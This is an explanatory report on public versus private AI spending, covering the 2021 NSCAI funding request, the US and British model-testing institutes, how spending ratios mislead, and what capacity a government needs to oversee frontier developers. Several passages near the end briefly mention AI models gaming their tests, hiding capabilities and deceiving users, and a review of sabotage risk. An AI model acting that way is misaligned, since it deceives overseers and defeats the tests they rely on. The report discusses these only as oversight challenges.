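# Public research capacity and private AI spending: what a government needs to oversee AI developers as an equal

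## The 2021 request for public AI money and the bodies that now test AI models

From the 1950s on, American researchers worked on artificial intelligence mostly in universities and nonprofit laboratories. Much of their money came from the federal government, above all from the Defense Department's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF). Federal research spending across all fields then fell from a peak of 1.86% of GDP in 1964 to 0.61% in 2017, according to *Accelerating AI Innovation*, a chapter of the 2021 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Around 2012 deep learning, which trains large layered networks on large amounts of data, began to beat older methods. It needed specialized chips and huge data sets, which the big technology companies had and most universities did not, and many researchers moved to those companies for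 the equipment and the salaries. Today a handful of companies, called frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose models.

A government that oversees these companies has to know what their models can do, judge whether a developer's safety claims hold up, and act on what it finds, for instance by demanding a fix or delaying a release. The first two tasks depend largely on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluations are most useful as pre-deployment testing, which happens before the developer releases the model, while there is still time to make changes. All of this takes public research capacity, meaning the money, staff, computing power and access that a government, or researchers it funds, need to study AI without relying on the developers. In 2021 the commission put a price on a large expansion of public AI research, though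 for purposes other than oversight.

### What the commission asked for

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The other thirteen members came from technology, national security, business and universities. The commission published a final report of about 750 pages on March 1, 2021.

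The commission's main request was for more federal spending on AI research and development outside the Department of Defense. That spending was about $1 billion in fiscal 2020, which began in October 2019. The commission wanted Congress to double it every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026, close to what the government spends on biomedical research (the National Institutes of Health had a budget of $41 billion in 2020). The money would go through several existing agencies and a new National Technology Foundation, which would turn science into working technology. The commission also asked for $8 billion a year for AI research for the Department of Defense.

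The commission set out these amounts in an appendix, the *Funding Recommendation Table*. Put side by side, the two research lines look like this:

| Fiscal year | Non-defense AI R&D | Defense AI R&D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2 billion | $8 billion | $10 billion |
| 2023 | $4 billion | $8 billion | $12 billion |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $8 billion | $16 billion |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $8 billion | $24 billion |
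| 2026 | $32 billion | $8 billion | $40 billion |

The defense column treats every amount as annual from fiscal 2022 unless marked otherwise, based on a note under the commission's table. Peterson (2021), in *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative*, described the $8 billion as a level to reach by 2025, up from about $1.5 billion. If so, the sums for the early years would be lower.

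People usually quote the figure of $40 billion. Schmidt and Work's *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* called it "a modest down payment on future breakthroughs" but gave neither a breakdown nor a period. The two lines add up to $40 billion only in fiscal 2026. They total $102 billion over all five years, so $40 billion cannot be the cost of the whole program. Peterson took it as an annual figure, and the arithmetic supports her, since federal AI research funding would have risen to that yearly rate by fiscal 2026.

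Federal Budget IQ's *AI Commission Makes Bold Funding Recommendations* (2021) sorted all of the commission's requests by agency, and the first-year requests also add up to roughly $40 billion. But more than half of that sum is grants for chip factories and a one-time education program, so it is very unlikely to be what Schmidt and Work meant by AI research. Federal Budget IQ put the whole package at more than $170 billion over several years. That total probably counts some money twice, because it includes both $62 billion for non-defense AI R&D and $51 billion for the National Technology Foundation, which the commission had named as one of the channels for the R&D money.

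### Why it asked

Competition with China was the main reason for the 2021 request. Schmidt and Work called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications, and they took seriously its ambition to overtake the United States within a decade. They told Congress that the United States was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era".

The commission also disliked how American research was organized. Schmidt and Work worried that only a few big companies and powerful states could afford the largest breakthroughs because the need for computing power and data kept rising. The commission argued that commercial agendas were narrowing the field to machine learning at the expense of other approaches. It cited a 2020 analysis of AI papers in which private-sector research covered a narrower range of topics than the rest of the literature, and in which elite universities that worked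 closely with industry had narrowed in the same way. In its action plan for the chapter, also titled *Accelerating AI Innovation*, the commission adopted the phrase "compute divide" for the gap between large companies and elite universities, which could afford cutting-edge work, and mid- and lower-tier universities, which could not.

The commission also cited a study which found that 131 AI professors left American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018, and another 90 kept only a part-time university post. The commission did not give the total number of AI professors, so the share who left is unclear. It also reported that 57% of new PhDs in AI and machine learning in North America went to industry in 2019. The loss of researchers to industry matters more for oversight than the rivalry with China does, because the people who move from a university to a developer are the same people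 a government would want to hire or fund to check that developer's work.

### How little of it was for oversight

According to the opening page of NSCAI's *The Final Report*, Congress gave the commission a mandate to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security and defense. The mandate was not to check up on developers, and the commission's requests reflect that. It asked for $25 million a year for AI testbeds at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, and $1.2 million for centers where independent third parties could test AI systems. Together that is about a quarter of one percent of the $10 billion it wanted for AI research in the first year.

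Even these two lines were only loosely about commercial models. The $1.2 million was for testing "national security-related AI systems that could impact U.S. persons", in a chapter on democratic values, which suggests systems that government agencies would use on the public. The $25 million was in a chapter on emerging threats, alongside cyber defense and disinformation. The action plan also proposed a wider network of testbeds across federal agencies, such as a test range for self-driving vehicles, a mock disaster site and a home full of sensors, all meant to bring useful products closer to market.

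The commission reserved none of the $32 billion in research money for the science of testing, though testing might have received a share. The action plan's eleven research priorities included testing and evaluation, as well as methods for assessing the risks of AI systems. The commission also wanted $21.5 million for officials responsible for the proper use of AI inside national security agencies. Its remedies elsewhere also put little emphasis on testing. It conceded that private technology had "vastly outpaced federal policies and regulations" and that effects on society had been largely an afterthought. In response, it proposed that the government become a better customer, that regions get innovation clusters, and that companies donate $1 billion over five years to AI research and education.

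The request still matters for oversight because research money pays for people and machines outside the companies. The commission wanted fellowships to keep researchers in universities and an initial $30 million a year for a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers and students who could not buy their own. A professor with that access can test a developer's claim even if Congress funded the access to outpace China.

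### What Congress did

Congress had dealt with part of the agenda before the report came out. The National AI Initiative Act, which became law on January 1, 2021, gave NSF's new AI research institutes a legal basis, set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI research, and ordered a task force to plan the research resource. Peterson reported that for fiscal 2025 the act authorized $1.06 billion for NSF, $262 million for the Department of Energy and $93 million for NIST. The total was about $1.4 billion, compared with the $16 billion the commission wanted for that year. An authorization only permits Congress to provide money later, and agencies can't spend the money until Congress appropriates it.

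The first reaction to the larger request was friendly but noncommittal. Two House subcommittees questioned Schmidt, Work and two other commissioners on March 12, 2021, and spent much of the hearing on the government's shortage of technical staff. Nobody asked directly about the overall funding. Federal Budget IQ concluded that readers should treat the total as "aspirational", given federal budget limits.

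The commission's hardware proposals did best. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives for semiconductor manufacturing, well above the $15 billion in grants the commission had listed. It also funded a national semiconductor center and a chip-packaging program much like the ones the commission had proposed. The law gave NSF its own technology directorate instead of creating an independent National Technology Foundation. It also authorized large funding increases for NSF, but later appropriations did not match them. Congress never adopted the proposed yearly doubling of non-defense AI R&D spending, and actual spending stayed far below the proposed amounts.

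### The two testing bodies

The government bodies that now test frontier models for the United States and Britain both date from November 2023, when the British government held an international summit on AI safety. Neither resulted from the commission's plan.

The American testing body began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Department of Commerce (2023) announced as a part of NIST that would develop standards for testing models, evaluate the most advanced ones and give researchers places to study new risks. It was to support an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed the same week. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had been used for too long as a pretext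 for "censorship and regulations". The center became industry's main point of contact in the government. It was to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign models and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

Since 2026 the center has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that President Trump told agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" in an executive order of September 2026. The new name probably follows from that order. The center's tasks hardly changed. The list on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the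 2025 list almost word for word, with the new abbreviation.

CAISSI's place in the government is less settled. In October 2026 The Information reported a plan to have three senior CAISSI officials answer to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A month later the center had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its safety reports on models, and had about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The executive branch created CAISSI and can rename or reorganize it at will. A bill text from the House Science Committee (2026), dated June 22, would have Congress establish a NIST center to measure the risks of AI systems under another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

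Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It describes itself as the first state-backed organization devoted to making advanced AI safe and beneficial. It tests the most powerful models before their developers release them, studies ways to reduce the risks, and advises other governments. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, and counts ten other countries that have set up similar bodies, often with British help. According to the paper, UK AISI's main weakness is that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it depends on developers' goodwill, much as CAISI depends on its voluntary agreements.

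## How to compare public and private AI spending

Most American comparisons of public and private AI spending use the same two numbers. The federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defense AI R&D in fiscal 2025, and investors put about $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024, about 33 times as much. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, a short analysis from the think tank CSIS, lists both alongside the commission's targets of $16 billion for fiscal 2025 and $32 billion for fiscal 2026.

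The ratio of 33 is a weak comparison because it uses figures from two different years, and because investors' money pays for much besides research. Matching only the years raises the ratio to 86, and other pairings give anything from 12 to about 180. A sounder comparison requires choosing the measure, matching the country and the year, separating research from purchases of AI, and comparing money spent for the same purpose.

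### Step 1: Choose the measure

The basic public figure is what Congress appropriates. Congress does not pass an AI budget, so the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research, asks agencies each year how much of their money goes to AI. Its latest count, from May 2026, includes programs that are mainly about AI and the AI portion of other programs, such as those in robotics or medical data (NITRD, 2026).

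The total for all agencies was $2.9 billion in fiscal 2022, according to NITRD. Later years look like this, with the second column leaving out the Defense Department (which the 2026 tables list as the Department of War) and its research agency DARPA:

| Fiscal year | All agencies | Without the Defense Department |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, actual | $3.12 billion | $2.47 billion |
| 2024, actual | $3.91 billion | $3.11 billion |
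| 2025, estimate | $4.19 billion | $3.34 billion |
| 2026, request | $2.82 billion | $2.19 billion |

Some of the growth may come from changes in counting. NITRD first put fiscal 2024 at $2.98 billion, based on what Congress had enacted, but the figure for the same year is $3.91 billion in the 2026 count. NITRD says this is because agencies tend to spend more than planned in high-priority fields, where more good proposals come in. Agencies may also now label more of their work as AI.

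The last row is a request from the president, and Congress may have provided more. People often mistake requests for spending, and the popular $3.3 billion figure seems to have started that way. The government requested $3.316 billion for AI research in fiscal 2025, and NITRD described its totals on its website as "nondefense". But NITRD's agency tables show that the request included about $676 million for the Defense Department, including DARPA, which left only $2.64 billion for non-defense research. The popular figure is about right only by coincidence, because the later estimate of non-defense spending was $3.34 billion.

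A summary of a budget request can also mislead. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported that the White House's fiscal 2026 budget would keep AI and quantum funding at the previous year's level while cutting NSF's budget by 55.8%. But in NITRD's tables, the 2026 request for AI research is a third below the 2025 estimate, and NSF's part falls from $890 million to $517 million.

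Another way to measure public money is to count the grants and contracts that agencies award. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), found $5.9 billion in federal AI awards for 2024, of which $5.05 billion was grants. This is much more than NITRD's figure for the same year. NSF alone accounts for about $1.9 billion of the grants, more than twice the $825 million of AI research it reported through NITRD. The difference is probably because Stanford HAI counts all later payments on an award once AI appears in it, including payments for other work. Either count is usable, but switching from one to the other within a series will create a false jump in spending.

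Private AI spending is usually measured by how much investment companies raise. Stanford HAI counts financing deals, such as venture capital rounds, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. By this measure, American AI companies took in $285.9 billion in 2025, up 160% from 2024. The figure leaves out what Google and Microsoft spend on AI from their own revenue. It also includes money when a company raises it, which can be years before the company spends it.

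Capital expenditure is spending on lasting assets, which for the big cloud companies are now mostly data centers and chips. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported about $91 billion in capital expenditure for 2025. Stanford HAI's figure for Google, more than $150 billion, looks too high, since the company's own accounts are the better source. Capital expenditure also includes spending that has little to do with AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

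Adding capital expenditure to investment raised can count the same money twice. *One Company Just Raised 37 Times the Entire Federal AI Research Budget* (Griffin, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. Amazon rents out computing power and Nvidia sells chips, so OpenAI will probably spend part of that money with them. Amazon can then spend what it receives on more data centers, and the money is counted again as capital expenditure. Announced plans are even harder to compare because their ranges can be very wide. The partners in Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture, said in January 2025 that they would invest between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029.

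The closest private match for a public research budget is a company's research expense. Publicly traded companies report this every year, but the figure covers all their products and rarely separates out AI. Estimates of computing costs help a little: Stanford HAI reproduces data from the research group Epoch AI that split OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing spending between research and inference, which means running finished models for users. Only the research portion is comparable to public research spending.

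Public and private figures should cover similar kinds of spending. Alphabet's $91 billion of capital expenditure in 2025 was 27 times the federal government's non-defense AI research spending in fiscal 2025. But capital expenditure pays for things like buildings and machines, while most of that research money pays for people and projects. Public spending on machines is a fairer comparison. Buntz (2026), in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*, reported a fiscal 2027 request of $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers. Alphabet's 2025 capital expenditure was about 76 times that, so the gap in equipment spending is nearly three times as wide as the first comparison suggests.

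### Step 2: Match the country and the year

Federal fiscal year 2025 ran from October 2024 to September 2025, while investment figures follow the calendar year. Fiscal 2025 therefore overlaps with calendar 2024 by only three months and is best compared with calendar 2025. The ratio of private to public spending for 2025 is $285.9 billion to $3.34 billion, or about 86. For 2024 it is $109 billion to $3.11 billion, or 35. The mismatched years in the popular version made little difference to a reader in 2024, but private investment then rose so fast that being off by one year now changes the ratio by more than half.

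Stanford HAI made a larger slip of this kind in the highlights of its policy chapter. It compared $20.4 billion of federal grants and contracts from 2013 to 2024 with the $285.9 billion that investors provided in 2025 alone, a ratio of 14. Private investment from 2013 to 2024 was about $471 billion, which gives a ratio of 23. The mismatched periods therefore made the government look better funded than it was, although the chapter's point was that public investment is modest.

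Griffin's "37 times" divides a 2026 funding round by federal research spending in fiscal 2025. The round is 56 times the fiscal 2026 request excluding defense, though final spending for that year may lower the ratio. Griffin writes for a company that sells grant-writing software, which has an interest in telling scientists that public money is scarce, but matching the years more closely would have made the headline ratio higher.

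The public and private figures should also cover the same country. Dividing worldwide private investment of $344.7 billion by American public research spending gives a ratio of 103, but this compares one government with investors worldwide. For China, the terms "public" and "private" also need careful definition. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese state-run investment funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That money is public, but it buys shares in companies and does not pay for independent research.

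A comparison meant to inform British oversight of AI should set British public spending against the spending of the companies whose models Britain tests. Investors put $5.9 billion into British AI companies in 2025, about a forty-eighth of the American amount. That figure is suitable for judging the balance of research within Britain, but it leaves out the American developers whose models the British government also tests. The same goes for the European Union, whose AI law applies to foreign developers that sell there.

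### Step 3: Separate research from purchases of AI

Governments also buy AI, and counting those purchases as research can make a small research program look large. Deltek's *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* (2024) found $21 billion in AI-related funding in the Defense Department's fiscal 2025 budget. Deltek sells market information to government contractors, who want to know about every program where they might sell something. Its count covers procurement as well as research, development and testing, which in a defense budget includes building weapons. NITRD's estimate of the department's AI research for the same year is $0.85 billion, about 4% of Deltek's figure.

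Adding Deltek's $21 billion to non-defense research would raise public spending to about $24 billion and lower the 2025 ratio of private to public spending from 86 to 12. The government would seem seven times closer to industry without having funded any more researchers. Owning a drone that recognizes targets, for example, does not help anyone check whether a new language model can assist with a cyberattack.

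European figures carry the same risk because Stanford HAI could count only purchasing contracts there, as comparable data on grants do not exist. British public bodies signed AI contracts worth $1.6 billion between 2013 and 2024, while private investment over the same years was about $28 billion, or about 18 times as much. This ratio does not show that Britain is closer to parity than the United States, because the British figure excludes research grants and, for many long-term contracts, includes the maximum an agency may spend rather than what it spent.

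The $285.9 billion in private investment also pays for salespeople, customer service, product design and the computing that serves users. Nobody publishes the research share, so 86 is an upper estimate of the ratio of investor-funded research to government research spending. The investment figure also leaves out research that large technology companies fund from revenue. These two errors have opposite effects on the ratio, and the available data do not show which is larger.

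### Step 4: Compare money spent for the same purpose

Even a total that counts only research combines very different kinds of work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) account for $1.26 billion, or 38%, of the $3.34 billion research total for fiscal 2025. NIH funds disease studies that use AI, and few of its grantees could test a frontier model. A comparison meant to inform oversight should match public and private spending on the same activity, either safety research or testing.

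Neither the government nor the private sector publishes separate figures for spending on AI safety. NITRD lists research on making AI systems interpretable and controllable among the government's priorities, but its tables divide spending by agency and broad field, with no line for safety. Stanford HAI reports $143.2 billion of private investment in 2025 in a category that combines governance with infrastructure, models and research, and it warns against reading the total as a measure of any one of these.

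The $143.2 billion in private money in this category is a poor measure of industry spending on AI governance, because nearly all of it probably went to data centers and model building. NIST, the parent agency of the American testing center, had about $55.5 million for AI research in fiscal 2025. The private total is about 2,600 times as large, but this doesn't mean industry outspends the government on AI governance by that ratio.

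A few smaller budget lines are more closely related to overseeing AI developers. The fiscal 2025 request included $30 million for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, to start building computing facilities for attacking AI models to find their weaknesses. NIST requested $94.8 million for AI research that year and received $55.5 million. Identifiable federal money for this work was therefore in the tens of millions of dollars, although universities do some safety research with general NSF grants that the tables don't list separately.

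The share of private AI investment that goes to safety research is unknown, so any comparison with public spending has to assume one. If 1% of the investment raised in 2025 went to safety research, that would be $2.9 billion, or about 50 times NIST's AI research money. If the share were 0.1%, the ratio would be about 5. A government that wants to know how its spending compares should therefore ask developers what they spend on safety research and testing, using one definition for all of them. Without a shared definition, one company could count ordinary product testing as safety work while another leaves it out.

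### How far the ratio moves

The table collects the main pairings. The federal figures in it exclude defense unless marked otherwise.

| Private figure | Public figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| US investment 2024, $109 billion | AI research, fiscal 2025, $3.34 billion | 33 |
| US investment 2024, $109 billion | AI research, fiscal 2024, $3.11 billion | 35 |
| US investment 2024, $109 billion | All AI grants and contracts 2024, defense included, $5.9 billion | 19 |
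| US investment 2025, $285.9 billion | AI research, fiscal 2025, $3.34 billion | 86 |
| US investment 2025, $285.9 billion | AI research, fiscal 2025, defense included, $4.19 billion | 68 |
| US investment 2025, $285.9 billion | Programs mainly about AI, fiscal 2025, $1.6 billion | about 180 |
| US investment 2025, $285.9 billion | AI research plus Deltek's defense total, about $24 billion | 12 |
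| US generative AI investment 2025, $163.6 billion | AI research, fiscal 2025, $3.34 billion | 49 |
| Alphabet's capital expenditure 2025, $91 billion | AI research, fiscal 2025, $3.34 billion | 27 |
| OpenAI's round of March 2026, $122 billion | AI research request, fiscal 2026, $2.19 billion | 56 |

For a general statement about the United States, the ratio of 86 is the best of these because it matches country and year and excludes weapons, though it still compares private investment with public research spending. If Congress had met the commission's target of $16 billion for fiscal 2025, the ratio would have been about 18. So most of the gap comes from the growth of private investment, and the commission's plan would have narrowed it but not come close to closing it.

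### Can private research replace public research?

A large ratio matters less if private money buys the same knowledge public money would have. CSIS argues that it doesn't, and calls public and private research complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more productive. In this account, the government pays for early ideas that no company can yet sell, and companies turn them into products. The current administration takes a similar position, with NITRD describing federal AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments".

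History gives the argument some support. Government grants paid for much of the early work on machine learning and neural networks, decades before either made money. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) notes that AlexNet, the image-recognition system that helped set off the deep learning boom in 2012, came from the University of Toronto.

Economists also expect this pattern because of spillovers, the benefits that research often brings to people who didn't pay for it. Suppose a project costs C and produces total benefits worth V, of which the company that funds it keeps a share s. The company will fund the project only if sV is greater than C, but society gains whenever V is greater than C. Projects with total benefits between C and C/s are therefore worth doing but go unfunded unless someone else pays.

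AI companies may keep only a small share of the benefits they create. Stanford HAI cites work by the economist William Nordhaus, who found in 2004 that innovators had historically kept only about 3% of the total benefits of major technologies. At that share, a company would turn down a $1 million project unless its total benefits to everybody exceeded $33 million. Stanford HAI also reports a survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. From the answers, the researchers estimated that Americans get $172 billion a year of value from these tools beyond what they pay, far more than the companies' American revenue.

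But these findings don't show that AI research in general is short of money. The 3% is an average over many past technologies, and investors who put $285.9 billion into AI companies in one year evidently expect to keep enough to make it worthwhile. The $172 billion measures what users gain from products, so it is little evidence of whether the research behind them is neglected. Companies in a race may even spend too much on some work, because each wants to reach a result a few months before its rivals, while the public gains little from having it sooner.

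Private money now pays for basic AI research too, so the old division of labor, in which the state pays for science and companies pay for products, no longer describes AI. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. Universities produced most of the notable machine learning models until 2014, but in 2023 industry produced 51 and universities 15, by Stanford HAI's count. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have teams that publish research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, so Griffin is wrong to claim that private investment did not fund it.

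Public and private research compete for the same people. According to Stanford HAI's 2024 brief, a computer science professor in the United States earned $113,000 a year on average, compared with about $335,000 for an AI research scientist at a company such as Meta. Private spending crowds out public research when it raises the price of researchers and chips, because each public dollar then buys less. This can happen even if the ideas from public and private research complement each other.

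It is hard to tell from recent totals whether public and private AI spending complement each other. Nondefense federal spending on AI research grew by about 7% between fiscal 2024 and 2025, while private AI investment in the United States grew by 160%. The rise in private investment didn't depend on a matching rise in public money that year. But if public research takes twenty years to pay off, as it did with neural networks, a one-year comparison would miss the effect. The claim that the two complement each other is therefore plausible for long-term science but unproven for AI as companies now practice it.

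The case for public spending is stronger when the goal is oversight, and it does not depend on the spillover argument. A developer can do excellent safety research and still have a commercial reason to drop a project, delay a finding or describe a result favorably, so more such research would not give a government an independent check. CSIS mentions interpretability, cybersecurity and privacy as fields where companies gain too little to invest enough. In these fields, having someone outside the company who can choose the question, run the experiment and publish the answer matters more to an overseer than the total spent.

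### Why a spending ratio says little about oversight

Between 2024 and 2025, the ratio of private investment to federal research spending rose from 35 to 86, but the government's ability to test a model did not change by a similar factor. If private funding fell by half, the ratio would also halve without any improvement in the government's ability to test models.

Matching the companies' spending is not a realistic goal. The Congressional Research Service put federal research and development spending across all fields at $192.2 billion in fiscal 2025. American AI companies raised about one and a half times that in 2025. AI makes up about 2% of the federal total, so even a tenfold increase in federal AI research and development would leave the government far behind.

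An overseer can work with much less money than a developer because it doesn't have to build the product. Stanford HAI estimates that Google spent almost $200 million on computing to train its Gemini Ultra model in 2023. A tester with access to the finished model avoids that cost and pays for staff, test design and the computing to run the tests. Lower public salaries make hiring difficult, but they also reduce the cost of each researcher who accepts.

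Some shortages do not show up in budgets. For example, a larger research grant would not give UK AISI the legal power to demand a model. A government could raise its AI research spending by a billion dollars through NIH and gain almost nobody who can judge a developer's safety claims. The money a government needs for oversight depends on which tests it wants to run, how quickly it needs the results, and how far it will rely on the developer's own work.

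## What counts as engaging developers as an equal

Governments will not match private investment in AI companies, so a government that wants to engage developers as an equal has to equal them in something other than money. Being an equal may mean having equal resources, knowledge or bargaining power, and a government can be far behind a developer in one of these and ahead in another.

### Resources, knowledge and bargaining power

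Equality of resources would mean comparable money, staff and computing power. The United States is far from it, since private AI investment in 2025 was about 86 times federal spending on non-defense AI research.

Equality of knowledge has two parts, information and expertise. Information means facts about a particular model, such as how the developer trained it and how it behaved in internal tests. The developer starts out with nearly all of this information but can easily share it. Expertise is the ability to make sense of the facts, and it takes years to acquire.

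The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished two kinds of expertise, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies their distinction to AI. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field themselves, while people with interactional expertise can't but know enough to question those who do. According to the paper, AI governance now relies on interactional expertise, which becomes less adequate when a model can game its tests or hide what it can do. An official can question an engineer closely about a test, but if the model misled the engineer, someone has to run a better experiment to find that out.

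Bargaining power is the ability to make the other side do something it would rather not do. A developer can turn down a voluntary test or hire away the official who asked for it. A government can refuse to buy the developer's products, and it has legal authority, which no company has. A legislature can order a company to open its records, fine it or forbid a sale. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the advocacy group Fathom, point out in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that only a government can set a minimum standard for every company, decide who is liable for harm, and license the organizations that check on developers.

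A government oversees a developer as an equal if it can reach its own conclusion about a safety claim, defend that conclusion against the developer's experts, and act on it even if the developer disagrees. Money matters only as far as it helps the government do these things. Legal authority can make up for a lack of money but not for a lack of expertise. A small agency with the right statute can obtain a developer's complete test records but may have nobody on staff who can tell whether the tests were any good.

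### Five levels of capacity

**Receiving reports.** At the lowest level, a government relies on what developers tell it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for example, require large developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). Officials who read them know more than the public, but they can't find out for themselves which internal models exist or what those models can do. The power to demand information is also of little use if an agency doesn't know whom to ask. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, treats mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks as the bare minimum. It also calls for whistleblower protection, which gives officials a second source when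 a report leaves something out.

**Judging the evidence.** At the next level, a government can tell whether a developer's tests support its conclusions. Its staff would ask, for instance, whether the testers switched off the safeguards before measuring what the model could do, and whether they tried hard enough to get a dangerous answer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts that review among the first audits at the lowest of its four "AI Assurance Levels". An audit at this level usually takes a few weeks, and the auditor gets access to several versions of the model and limited confidential information. A government institute with the same access could do the same work.

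**Repeating the tests.** A government at this level can rerun a developer's tests and compare the results. Brundage and colleagues place this at their second assurance level, where auditors repeat a sample of the company's evaluations to check that it ran them as described. The work takes months and requires test logs, staff interviews and partial access to the model's internals.

Aviation has a recent example. In September 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Boeing began taking weekly turns doing the final safety checks on new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA saw that its inspectors and Boeing's were getting similar results, and in July 2026 it let Boeing resume doing all of these checks, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026). The FAA tested how far it could trust Boeing before relying on it. But repeating a test can't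 show that it measures the wrong thing, because a flawed test will give the same wrong answer each time.

**Devising new tests.** A government can also write its own tests, using data the developer doesn't have. Since 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic could not do this well alone, because the law keeps most of the relevant facts secret. A government can also get outside help. In October 2026 the data company Scale, in partnership with CAISSI, published DualChem, a set of questions meant to help agencies judge the chemical risks of AI models (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). That saves an agency from hiring a team of chemists, but it raises the problem of independence again, because Meta, which develops AI models itself, bought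 49% of Scale in 2025.

**Building frontier models.** No government appears to have built a frontier model. Switzerland's Apertus, one of the better-known public models, was well behind the best commercial models when two federal universities and the national supercomputing center released it in September 2025. A government with its own frontier model would still need the other four abilities, because it would learn little from that model about what a private developer has trained.

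### Which decisions need which level

| Decision | Lowest level that is usually enough |
|---|---|
| Which developers and models to look into, and whether to investigate an incident | Receiving reports |
| Whether to accept a developer's safety case, and whether to license a private auditor | Judging the evidence |
| How far to rely on a developer's own tests in future, and whether its published results are accurate | Repeating the tests |
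| Whether to delay a release that the developer considers safe, and where to set a legal limit on a dangerous capability | Devising new tests |
| Whether the state could do without private suppliers | Building frontier models |

The level a government needs for a release decision depends on what the developer has found. If the developer's own tests show that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, officials who can read the results have grounds to object. If the developer reports that a model is safe but officials suspect it isn't, they need to run their own tests.

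Setting legal limits may take more work than it seems. *The Closing Window* warns that benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for AI models, often miss important capabilities, and that scores are hard to translate into levels of risk. A legislature that copies a threshold from a company's policy also adopts the company's view of how much risk is acceptable.

Some safety research requires training models, for instance to find out how a model comes to deceive its users. But researchers can do much of this work with small models, so it is a reason for a state to fund their computing power and only a weak reason for it to build frontier models itself.

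### Must an overseer match private spending?

The pessimistic argument about public oversight has four premises:

1. To oversee a developer, a government has to know about as much as the developer does.
2. It can learn that much only by building frontier models itself.
3. Building them costs about what the developers spend.
4. No government will spend that much.

If all four premises are true, no government can oversee frontier developers. The premise about government spending is safe enough, barring a war or similar emergency. The premise about cost is roughly right, because a state would have to buy the same chips and hire from the same pool of people. The argument fails on the other two premises.

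An overseer doesn't have to know as much as a developer, because it has to decide whether the evidence for a design's safety is good enough rather than find a design that works. In American aircraft certification, a manufacturer has to show that its aircraft complies with the rules, and the FAA decides whether it has done so. If the evidence is too weak, the agency can refuse approval without knowing whether the aircraft is dangerous.

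This depends on who bears the burden of proof. An agency that must prove a model dangerous before it can act needs to know much more than one that can wait for the company to prove it safe. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can refuse a release, so in practice they have to persuade the developer that something is wrong. The first premise is therefore closer to the truth for today's AI testers than for the FAA. The premise is stronger still when models hide their abilities, because the developer's evidence may then be wrong even if no one lied.

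Experience suggests that a government can learn enough about frontier models without building one. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes found safety issues in models before release, which the developers then fixed. Neither institute had built a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues also say that insiders miss problems because close-knit teams talk themselves out of doubts and companies with a launch date press safety staff to sign off early. Still, people who have never trained a model will have trouble judging how someone else trained theirs. A government can solve this by hiring a few people who have trained one.

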